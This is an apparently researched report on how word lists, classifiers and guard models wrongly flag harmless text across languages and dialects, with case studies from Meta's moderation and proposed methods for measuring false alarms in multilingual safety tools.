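The Kenyan case shows most clearly how an error can survive human review. *Tugeges* comes from a word in Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, that means "to stare in puzzlement". Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, defining it as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. By then, many Kenyans were using it more broadly for anyone who followed a politician blindly. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes how, in early 2025, Meta's software automatically removed a comment containing the word and gave the commenter a strike.

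The author appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal. The moderator was following the rules, since the word was on the list and no exception seemed to apply. Meta reconsidered the word only after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment in July 2025, five months after the author posted it. People reviewing individual posts cannot correct a bad entry unless they can challenge the list.

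Meta audits its lists, but a word's meaning can change between audits. The Board asked Meta to consult affected groups and civil society organisations during these audits, though local opinion may still be divided. In 2024, Kenya's national cohesion commission warned people that *tugeges* was hurtful and dehumanising, but did not include it in its own hate speech lexicon.

Two of the cases in the table, the Turkish video from Berlin and the Indian one, are more recent. They were among five posts the Board dealt with in June 2026 that contained slurs in a positive or self-referential context. Meta's rules already allowed such uses, so the removals were enforcement mistakes. Meta restored all five posts after the Board asked about them, according to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), which does not say whether software or reviewers made the mistakes.

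### Words, classifiers and reviewers

Meta moderates posts with lists of banned words, thousands of human reviewers, and classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to estimate whether a post breaks a rule. Any of these can lead to a post being wrongly removed. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) found problems with all three when it reviewed how Meta handled Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review, which BSR published in September 2022.

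| Source of error | What BSR found |
|---|---|
| Blocked word | Searches did not show posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa |
| Classifier | The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects |
| Reviewers | Arabic posts may not have reached people who understood the dialect |

The hashtag block is the only error in the table that BSR traced to a particular word. A worker at one of Meta's contractors put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags while adding terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Many people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the error the next day. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve new entries and that the company check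 the quality of those entries.

The other two sources of error can reinforce each other. Classifiers learn from reviewers' past decisions, so if reviewers misread a dialect, the classifiers are likely to repeat their mistakes, even if every word list is removed.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew posts per user in Israel and Palestine. It also found evidence that Meta missed more harmful posts in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it had no working Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had recently lost Hebrew-speaking staff. BSR did not publish error rates because the internal data were not reliable enough, and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. The comparison therefore supports a difference in how Meta moderated the two languages, but not an estimate of its size.

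The crisis also shows why platforms are tempted to rely on simple rules. On the busiest days, cases rose to as much as ten times their usual number, and Meta had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. A word list can handle such a surge immediately, but wrong removals also do the most damage at these times, because journalists and witnesses are trying to report events. BSR found that users kept the strikes they received for wrongly removed posts unless they appealed.

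In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no measurements. In its earlier reply to the Board about *shaheed*, Meta also declined to publish accuracy figures by language or region, so outsiders cannot check whether the change has worked.

Dialect causes similar problems elsewhere. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying how platforms moderate Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. An estimated 100 million people speak the Maghrebi dialects alone. CDT (2025) describes all four as "low resource", meaning that developers have little text to train accurate models on, and reports that moderation was inconsistent and users' experiences of it differed.

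For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful posts in the same four languages. The study covers automated moderation as a whole, and interviews cannot measure what share of wrong removals banned words cause. A shortage of training data mainly weakens classifiers, but it may also make word lists more attractive, as it did when Meta built Toxicity-200.

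### Fewer automatic removals since 2025

Companies have their strongest case for acting on words when violence is likely. After fighting broke out between Russia and Ukraine in 2014, people on each side reported the other's long-standing slang name for them as hate speech. Facebook began removing both names, *moskal* for Russians and *khokhol* for Ukrainians. Allan acknowledged that the decision was unpopular at first on both sides, but thought it important in the middle of a conflict.

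In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on automation and more on user reports to enforce its rules on hateful conduct, including slurs. It made an exception for countries in crisis. It also kept automatic removal in Kenya, where more than a thousand people died in violence after a disputed election, and plans to continue it until the 2027 election. Software could therefore still remove the *tugeges* comment after the announcement. The Board accepted Meta's reasons for acting early in Kenya, but warned that automatic removal could suppress legitimate political speech.

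If platforms remove fewer posts automatically, word lists should take down fewer harmless ones, but more abuse may also stay online. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 Facebook posts that its researchers judged to be serious hate speech. After a month, 100 (43%) were still public. The researchers reported all 100 through ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three, then a few more on appeal.

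The researchers found many of the posts through keyword searches and referrals, and some users may have deleted their own posts, so the 43% is not a miss rate for all hate speech in Myanmar. The researchers also did not measure how many harmless posts Facebook removed, so the study does not show whether problems like those with *kalar* have become rarer. About three-quarters of the posts mocked people's identity or used slurs, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat. Such accusations can be made entirely in ordinary words, which a list of slurs would not catch.

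## Do classifiers and narrower rules make fewer of these errors?

Narrower rules prevent many false matches, and a good classifier can often distinguish a harmless use of a word from a harmful one. But classifiers also flag harmless text, at rates that vary by language and dialect.

### The case for word lists

Gold and colleagues filtered German web pages with word lists and simple rules before they used any trained model, because these steps take much less computing. In one crawl they started with 2.3 billion pages and had 3.6 million left before removing duplicates, mostly because they had dropped pages in other languages, so a slower program then had far fewer pages to process.

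Anyone can also inspect a list. A Swedish speaker who finds *slut* on it can predict that it will flag harmless Swedish text, and that won't change until someone edits the list. Somebody has to test a classifier to learn how it treats the same word, and the result may soon be out of date. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent 2,332 test messages three times to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud and abuse. The decision differed between runs for 3.2% of the messages, and the company released new versions almost daily during the study.

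Word lists are easier than classifiers to make for many languages. Meta made lists for 200. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting text in 1,811 languages for the Swiss model Apertus but training toxicity classifiers for only nine. Broad coverage is a weaker argument for lists if the list hardly works, as with ETOX in Hindi.

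Some developers also think it worse to miss harmful text than to lose harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they chose to remove too much rather than too little. They could do this because they had hundreds of billions of tokens of English, and when filtering left them short, they repeated a little of the remaining text. Repetition would not help much in a language with a few hundred web pages, where a lost page may be the only one on its subject.

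### Exceptions, minimums and thresholds

Exception lists can protect words such as *document* and *cumhuriyet* from a filter for *cum*, once somebody has noticed the error. They can't distinguish between two words with the same spelling. If an operator exempts *slut* to allow the Swedish word, the English insult gets through too, unless the exemption applies only to text that the system has identified as Swedish.

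A filter can also require two matches before it flags a page. Suppose harmless pages contain an average of 0.1 accidental matches each, and the matches are independent. About 9.5% of the pages have at least one match, but only 0.5% have two or more, so the rule prevents about 19 in 20 of the mistakes that a one-match rule would make. Real matches are less independent. The Swedish sentence about a film that starts at six (*sex*) and ends (*slut*) at eight contains two different entries from the English list in ten words. Many of the documents that mOSCAR's two-word rule flagged were harmless. Such a rule also misses a short post with a single slur.

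A share-of-words threshold, such as the 0.5% that Gold and colleagues use, takes length into account.

| Length of text | Listed words allowed |
|---|---|
| 150 words | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 |
| 1,000 words | 5 |
| 5,000 words | 25 |

The rule mainly protects long pages, which a one-match rule like C4's is most likely to remove. It does not protect texts of fewer than 200 words. For example, a 150-word German advertisement for a blanket would exceed the limit if it used *dick* ("thick") once.

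In the crawl described above, this step removed 33,421 of 3.68 million documents, or 0.9%, compared with about 8% for C4's word filter. But Gold and colleagues had already removed pages from known adult sites and most poor-quality pages, so the difference doesn't measure how much less strict the threshold is. Removing the adult sites first may even have raised the share of mistakes among the 33,421, since it left fewer pages for the list to remove correctly.

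### A list first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to choose which documents a classifier should read. They asked a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky biology and check that each term was relevant to biological risks on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risky papers rather than in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The makers of a toxicity list could similarly test their entries against harmless text in every language the list will be used on.

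Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data without further checks. More than 90% of documents fell into this group, so the classifier ran on only a small share of them, and the most thorough version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

By itself, the list caught 98% of the risky documents in a test set of scientific papers and texts adapted from them, but 42% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The figures imply that it flagged about half of all the harmless texts. When the researchers added web pages to the test, the share of flagged documents that were harmless rose to 56%, partly because they took those pages from ones the list had already flagged.

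The researchers then compared models trained with and without the classifier. They tested each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25%.

| | No filter | List alone | List, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage training documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Questions on risky biology answered correctly | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Same, without questions that models could answer from the choices alone | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

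The classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the list had selected for removal, and the resulting model had about as little knowledge of risky biology as the model whose data was filtered by the list alone throughout. Removing those extra documents therefore seems to have achieved almost nothing. However, the comparison covers only the last 50 billion tokens of training, because both models trained on data filtered by the list alone for the first 500 billion.

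All of this was in English, and the target was a technical subject. A term like *canarypox virus* is less likely than a short obscenity to match everyday words by chance. In other languages, the method works only if the classifier can handle the language of the text it receives. An English list might send it a Swedish page containing *slut*, and a classifier trained on English might then remove the page because the language is unfamiliar. A classifier also can't catch what the list misses, such as Hindi abuse typed in Latin letters.

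### Removing the top 5% in each language

The Apertus developers detected toxicity with classifiers rather than a word list. They trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. A multilingual model turned each document into a list of numbers representing its content, and a small network for the document's language converted those numbers into a toxicity score. The developers then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

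Because the share is fixed, a classifier that scored all German text too high would still remove only 5% of German pages. But error rates can still differ between languages when the same share is removed from each. The example below assumes perfect classifiers and one million pages in each of two languages.

| | 6% of pages are toxic | 1% of pages are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 60,000 | 10,000 |
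| Pages removed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless pages removed | 0 | 40,000 |
| Toxic pages left | 10,000 | 0 |

In the language with less toxic text, 80% of the removed pages are harmless, even though the classifier ranked every page correctly. Real classifiers also make mistakes. The training examples for Apertus came with scores for five kinds of harm, and the developers counted any text with a score above zero on any of them as toxic. A mildly biased remark therefore received the same label as a violent threat.

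Text in the other languages did not go through a toxicity filter at this stage. This spared small languages from a bad list or an unsuitable classifier, but it also left their toxic pages in the data. Most of the multilingual text came from FineWeb2, which had already filtered it by web address.

### Filtering single tokens in context

A token ban stops a model from writing a word in any context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filters individual tokens from the training data, using a small classifier that labels each occurrence of a token according to the surrounding text. One version of the method leaves unwanted tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a special marker.

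If applied to insults, this method could hide *slut* in an abusive English sentence but leave it in a Swedish one, so the model would still learn the Swedish word and could use it later. It might mistakenly hide a token or two in an English introduction to Romanian, whereas C4's filter would drop the whole page. Such passages can be valuable training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

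The experiments used English educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge without harming related subjects. For models with 521 million parameters, they compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents. The experiments did not test the method on insults or on other languages.

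The advantage was large in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still remove unwanted knowledge effectively if the developer lowers its cutoff and trains for long enough. This is useful when the developer wants to remove a subject no matter what else is lost. But a lower cutoff removes more harmless tokens, and small languages are the most likely to have poor classifiers.

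### Classifiers can learn word lists too

A classifier can behave much like a word list if its training examples make certain words a reliable sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0*, the report on a guard model with training data in 46 languages, explains that if every training example containing *malware* or *suicide* is unsafe, the classifier can score well by reacting to the word. It will then block people who want to remove malware or prevent a suicide.

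*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a remedy that pairs each kind of harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. The harmless request keeps as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose, such as history or law enforcement. Sensitive words alone then no longer predict the label, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence. The developers made 155,769 of these harmless counterparts. They kept each pair together when dividing the data, so that the model could not train on one half and be tested on the other.

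The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step for Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guard models, but its example is less convincing. It pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This teaches the model that *make* is harmless, but *bomb* appears only in the unsafe example. To protect the student who is afraid of bombing a test, the harmless sentence would have to contain *bomb*.

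Neither remedy is designed for words that are spelled the same in two languages but have unrelated meanings. Someone translating an English pair about sexual insults into Swedish has no reason to use the Swedish word *slut*, which means "end", so developers would have to add ordinary Swedish sentences that contain it.

A classifier can also learn to penalise a dialect from biased labels. Sabadin and colleagues review a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the annotators.

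Developers now often use language models to label examples, as Alibaba did for much of Qwen3Guard's training data, but this may not remove the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English. The average difference in toxicity ratings was 0.09, much smaller than the 0.77 difference in ratings of professionalism.

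### How often do guard models flag harmless text?

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but its training data is concentrated in a few of them. Chinese and English make up nearly half of the 1.19 million examples. Eleven other languages, including Korean and Thai, account for most of the rest, and all remaining languages together make up less than 6%.

Its developers report F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful text caught. Models with the same F1 can have very different false-alarm rates. Suppose two guard models each check 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. One catches 900 of the harmful prompts and flags 100 harmless ones, while the other catches 950 and flags 160. Both have an F1 of 0.90, but their false-alarm rates are 10% and 16%.

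Guard models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026) reports tests of its developers' two guard models and four public ones on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The larger of the developers' models came within one F1 point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on all four overall measures, but on one measure of false alarms it flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts, less than half the Qwen3Guard model's rate. On the hardest prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look toxic, Qwen3Guard models flagged 73% to 82%. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the rates would be much lower in ordinary use because the prompts are deliberately difficult. The results also don't show which languages had the most errors.

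Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", for text that some services would allow and others would not. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The 4-billion-parameter model has a reported average F1 of 89.3 on English prompts, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each of seven benchmarks. With a single mode throughout, the average is 85.6 for strict and 86.2 for loose. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit the next text.

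Even within one language, a guard model can work better in some places than in others. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, point to 媳婦, which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. They trained a version of Meta's Llama Guard on Taiwanese chatbot requests and forum posts. On held-out text from the same sources, Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts, while their model flagged 0.2%. If about 7% of prompts are unsafe, as in their data, Qwen3Guard would raise roughly 360 false alarms per 10,000 prompts and their model about 20.

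Their model had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same places. The result still shows that support for a language does not guarantee good performance in all its regional forms. In their analysis, 18 of 21 false alarms involved political topics. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which its developers define as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. Qwen3Guard may sometimes flag text on these topics even when it contains no falsehood.

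Tuzhykov measured false alarms in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The last column gives the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well.

| Harmless messages | False-alarm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.4% |
| Ukrainian, written in Ukrainian | 4.3% | 2.1% to 8.7% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.6% |
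| Surzhyk | 0% | 0% to 7.6% |

The service flagged seven of the messages written in Ukrainian, all from a group of 36 that closely resembled harmful messages but left out the harmful part. In English it flagged three of 111 such messages. It flagged none of the 12 translated ones, so a test that used only translations might have missed the problem. However, the numbers are small, the intervals overlap, and language models wrote all the messages. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and paid for the study.

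These tests were not designed to include harmless words that look like insults in another language. A multilingual guard model should handle most of them better than a word list does, because the surrounding words make it obvious that a sentence is in Swedish, for example. Surrounding words are less likely to help with usernames and search queries, or in languages that were rare in the model's training data.

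A classifier can also score the same content differently in two languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's moderation service, a joking exchange in Portuguese in which one person swears and threatens to break the other, who laughs and says, "let's go!" The service did not flag the Portuguese version, but the violence score rose by 0.9 when the exchange was translated into English. The developers consider the English result wrong. In this case the error would have affected the English speaker, but one example can't show how common such differences are.

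Classifiers also make errors on English dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests safety filters for image generators on prompts in five dialects. One text filter flagged harmless dialect prompts too often, with a gap of 28 percentage points for a variety labelled ChcE, apparently Chicano English. Another caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in dialect. Without a filter, the image generator treated the dialects much the same, so the filters seem to have caused most of the difference. This fits the June 2026 audit of English web text, in which guardrails showed much the same pattern across groups as the C4 word list.

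### Perspective API and German

Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another service.

The best-documented language error in Google's Perspective API concerns German. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compares its scores for Twitter conversations and randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries in several languages. German text consistently received higher toxicity scores than text in any other language. The Wikipedia result is the stronger evidence of error, because encyclopaedia summaries contain little abuse in any language. A platform that used one cutoff for every language would therefore have flagged more harmless text in German than in the others. The researchers suspected the training data or the model but could not find the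 cause, because Google did not let outsiders inspect either.

The study is three years old, and Google may have corrected the error since. Once Perspective closes, outsiders won't be able to check this or repeat older studies that used its scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of repeatability as a lesson about relying on such services for measurement. Even Chu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which Taiwanese prompts people should label. By contrast, anyone with a copy of C4's word list can still run it and get the same matches as in 2019.

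## How could multilingual safety tools measure the damage?

No study cited here has systematically run word lists over harmless text in many languages, though the lists and the text are easy to get. A developer could do this in the four steps below. Researchers have tried parts of each step, mostly for other purposes.

| Step | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
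| Run every list over harmless text in every language | Checking lists against their own languages, for eight languages | Checking lists against other languages |
| Work out how often each language meets each list | Testing language identification on web text | Combining those results with false-alarm rates |
| Have native speakers judge removed text, and publish it | Small reviews of flagged text, and the C4 versions with and without the word filter | The same for every language in a multilingual corpus |
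| Test token bans on harmless text | Comparing translation quality with and without a ban | Measuring lost probability and blocked sentences |

### A table of lists and languages

The developer first needs harmless text in every language the tool will process. FLORES-200 is a convenient start. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced both this benchmark and Toxicity-200, describes 2,009 public sentences that professionals translated into more than 200 languages. The content is the same in every language, so a difference in subject cannot explain why one language has more false alarms than another.

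A program then runs every list over every language, with the same matching rule and the same treatment of capitals and accents as the real tool. For 200 lists and 200 languages, this means about 80 million checks of one sentence against one list, which is little work for a computer. People need to read only the matches, to set aside any that a list was right to flag. The result is a table of false-alarm rates like this one, which uses invented figures:

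| List applied | Danish text | English text | Turkish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| English | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each list applied to text in its own language. Errors there come mostly from ambiguous words and from the vocabulary of dialects and communities. The other cells show cross-language collisions. In this example, the English list harms Danish text more than English text, and a developer who tested each list only on its own language would miss that.

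Costa-jussà and colleagues came closest to filling in the diagonal when native speakers checked the matches in about 1,000 machine-translated FLORES-200 sentences per language. They published false discovery rates, but their counts also give false-alarm rates of 1.9% for Kinyarwanda, 0.9% for Western Persian, 0.2% for Basque and 0.1% or less for the other five languages. FLORES-200's human translations would make a better test, because a translation model can add words that a person would not.

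The program should also record which entry caused each match, so that the developer can rank the entries. Suppose the English list flags 40 of 2,000 harmless Danish sentences, and 30 of the 40 contain *slut*, which means "finished" in Danish. If two of those 30 also contain *sex*, deleting *slut* from the list would stop only 28 sentences from being flagged. The most useful ranking therefore orders entries by how many sentences each one flags alone.

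### Which list does each text meet?

The second step weights each rate in the table by how often a language's text meets that list:

false-alarm rate for a language = sum over all lists of (share of its text that meets the list × that list's false-alarm rate on it)

Suppose 95% of harmless Danish text meets the Danish list and software mistakes the other 5% for English.

| List | Share of Danish text | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless texts |
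|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 95% | 0.1% | 95 |
| English | 5% | 2% | 100 |
| Both | 100% | 0.195% | 195 |

The misrouted 5% causes slightly more than half of the errors. Halving either the Danish list's error rate or the share of misrouted text would reduce the total to about 148. Deleting *slut* from the English list would reduce it to 125, because the list would flag 12 of the 2,000 Danish sentences instead of 40, but the list would then miss the English insult. An exception for Danish text would not help, because the software misidentifies the misrouted text as English.

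The shares are harder to obtain than the false-alarm rates. They have to come from text like the text the tool will process, but most tests of language identification use cleaner text. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than eighty people labelled lines of web text in 109 language varieties. Eight common language-identification programs did worse on this text than on the usual tests for many languages.

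Even this test probably understates how much text in other languages would be checked against the English list. The researchers used existing programs to find pages in each language, so they missed pages that no program recognised. To remove stray English, they also deleted many lines that another program labelled as English. They exempted five languages, including Nigerian Pidgin and Irish, because the program mislabelled too many of their lines. In the other languages, this step may have removed some of the lines that a real tool would check against the English list. They also dropped lines of fewer than ten characters, which are the hardest to identify.

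A developer should measure recall, the share of a language's text that the program labels correctly. Unlike precision, recall does not depend on how common the language is, so results from a test set carry over better to the web. Recall can be very low for closely related languages. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 1,060 Latin-script sentences by Serbian members of parliament. Its program labelled 54% of them as Serbian, and GlotLID, a widely used alternative, labelled 32% as Serbian. The previous version of OpenLID had no label for Serbian in Latin script, and half of the "Bosnian" text in one large web corpus was actually Serbian.

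A high rate of misrouting does not necessarily cause many false alarms. Serbian and Croatian share most of their vocabulary, usually with the same meanings, so a Croatian list may flag much the same Serbian text as a Serbian list would. Sending 46% of Serbian text to the wrong list could therefore do less harm than sending 5% of Danish text to the English one. Checking this requires the false-alarm table.

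Some sentences have no single correct language label. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases, gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Danish and Norwegian are similarly close, so a full calculation for Danish would also need a row for the Norwegian list.

The calculation also needs a row for text without a language label. Some developers accept a label only if two language identification programs agree on it. On a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter accounts, OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID never agreed, so this rule would have left every account unlabelled. If the tool checks unlabelled text against the English list by default, this cautious rule could increase the number of collisions.

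### How much text is enough?

If a list has a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent harmless texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Harmless texts tested, with no false alarm | Highest plausible rate | Harmless texts lost per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
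| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,012 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 2,009 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A perfect result on all the public FLORES-200 sentences is therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.15%, which is higher than the Danish list's rate in the example. That limit assumes the sentences are independent, but many come from the same article. The full set of 3,001 sentences comes from 842 articles, so the public part probably covers about 560. If errors within an article always occurred together, the test would be equivalent to one on about 560 independent texts, and the limit would be about 0.5%. The true limit is between 0.15% and 0.5%.

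Comparing two dialects takes more text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 harmless texts in each dialect. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the number rises to about 23,500. If the texts are already known to be harmless, this is less work than it sounds, because the program does the searching and would flag only about 70 texts in total at those lower rates.

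### What formal translations leave out

FLORES-200 sentences come from Wikinews (a news site), Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professionals translated them from English into careful written language, so they include little of the text most likely to cause false alarms. A professional translator won't type *ano* ("anus") for *año* ("year"), as a Spanish speaker may in a text message. Professionals also write Hindi in its own script, so the test misses any collisions in Hindi typed in Latin letters, which people often mix with English.

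FLORES-200 contains many names, but they skew towards the English-speaking world. A word list could therefore pass the test in Thai or Danish without being checked against a single ordinary local surname.

The translations also vary in quality. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of the current version. The speakers found no errors in 34 of the Japanese sentences, 27 of the Asante Twi, 12 of the South Azerbaijani and only one of the Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. These counts are rough because each language had only one reviewer, but the difference between Japanese and Jinghpaw is large.

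One of the errors directly affects word lists. South Azerbaijani uses an invisible character to separate certain letters within a word, which the translators often replaced with a space or left out. A whole-word search could therefore match a fragment that does not normally stand alone, or miss a word it would find in ordinary writing.

FLORES-200 can also make dialects look more alike than they are. For some varieties of Arabic, translators adapted the Modern Standard Arabic version instead of starting from the English. If they kept a standard word where speakers would use a local one, a test using this text would miss any false alarm the local word causes.

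*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) is a less formal set of 1,750 sentences, which linguists wrote in languages such as Hindi, Indonesian and Russian before anyone translated them into English. The sentences include dialogue, social media posts and comments, and the linguists were asked to use slang, emojis and names. By March 2026 the set was available in 275 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT*. However, the linguists invented the posts, most of the 275 versions are translations, and the linguists were not asked to write sentences that mix languages.

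Real text is the best complement. The labelled web lines in CommonLID could be used for the first two steps, to measure how often a list flags text in a given language and how often software sends that text to the wrong list. The lines were not chosen to be harmless, so native speakers would have to judge every match.

### Asking native speakers about removed text

Tests on harmless text give the false-alarm rate. To find the false discovery rate, native speakers have to read a random sample of what the tool removed. The sample size needed depends very little on how much text the tool removed.

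| Removed texts reviewed | Margin of error if about half are harmless |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points either way |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 2,400 | 2 points |

These numbers apply to each language separately. Two people reviewing 400 texts in each of 200 languages would make 160,000 judgements, which would take about 1,300 hours at 30 seconds each. A developer could begin with 100 texts per language, which is enough to distinguish a list that is wrong 10% of the time from one wrong 60% of the time. The developer could then put more effort into the languages with bad results.

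Reviewers' answers depend on the question they are asked. In their audit of English filters, Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators whether they would remove the text, what harm could come from keeping it and what harm could come from removing it. These questions suit a filter better than asking whether the text is toxic, because crude text can still be worth keeping.

Their two annotators agreed on 85% of the judgements, but because both wanted to keep most texts, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. The usual correction for chance gives a score of 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer should publish this score with the results and use reviewers who speak the dialect or belong to the community concerned. The developer should also mix in some unflagged texts at random, so that reviewers do not assume every text is suspect.

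The developer should then publish what the tool removed, as Dodge and colleagues did by releasing C4 with and without its word filter. Other researchers can check the reviewers' judgements and look for languages the developer overlooked. Some removed pages will contain abuse or private information, so for text from a public web archive, the developer could instead publish each page's address and the list entry it matched, and others could retrieve the page themselves. Stranisci and colleagues also want anyone who releases a word list to document how often it flags text about different groups.

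### Measuring a token ban

A token ban leaves no removed text to review, so its damage must be measured in other ways. Three are possible with a set of harmless reference sentences in each language.

**Lost probability.** The model reads a reference sentence one token at a time. At each step *t*, the program adds up the probability *P*ₜ of every token that the ban would forbid there. Over *T* steps, the average change in the model's predictions is

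(1 / *T*) × Σₜ log₂ [1 / (1 − *P*ₜ)] bits

The average can hide serious damage. Suppose the ban removes a probability of 0.001 at 999 steps and 0.70 at one step, where a Swedish sentence needs *slut*. The average loss is only 0.003 bits, yet that one step accounts for more than half of the total. The developer should also report the largest losses and the words involved.

For the **blocked sentences** test, the program splits each reference sentence into the model's usual tokens and counts the sentences that contain a banned token or sequence. The model can no longer write those sentences with their usual tokens, though it may be able to spell a blocked word with other tokens, as SeamlessM4T did with *porqueria*. This test is the easiest of the three to run because it needs only the tokenizer and the ban list.

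Tools should report results per sentence as well as per token, because tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others. If banned tokens make up 0.1% of the text and occur independently, a sentence has about a 3% chance of containing one if it takes 30 tokens, and about a 6% chance if it takes 60 tokens in another language.

A developer can measure a ban's effect on translation quality by having the model translate harmless text with and without the ban, then comparing both versions with a human translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for MinTox, but they averaged the scores over all sentences, most of which the ban had not changed. The developer should report the loss separately for the sentences that changed and have a bilingual speaker read those sentences.

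Measuring the damage takes more than one automatic score. MinTox lowered BLEU for written translation, but BLASER 2.0, a score produced by a trained model, rose slightly from 4.01 to 4.02. Even a good synonym lowers BLEU, so the two scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a ban did harm.

The studies of token bans cited here do not report the first two measures for harmless text across languages. The developer also needs to check that the model was not trained on the reference sentences. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose training data included FLORES-200. A model that has memorised a sentence may give each next word in it a probability close to 1, so banning one of those words would look more damaging than it would be in new text.

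### Test sets that developers could reuse

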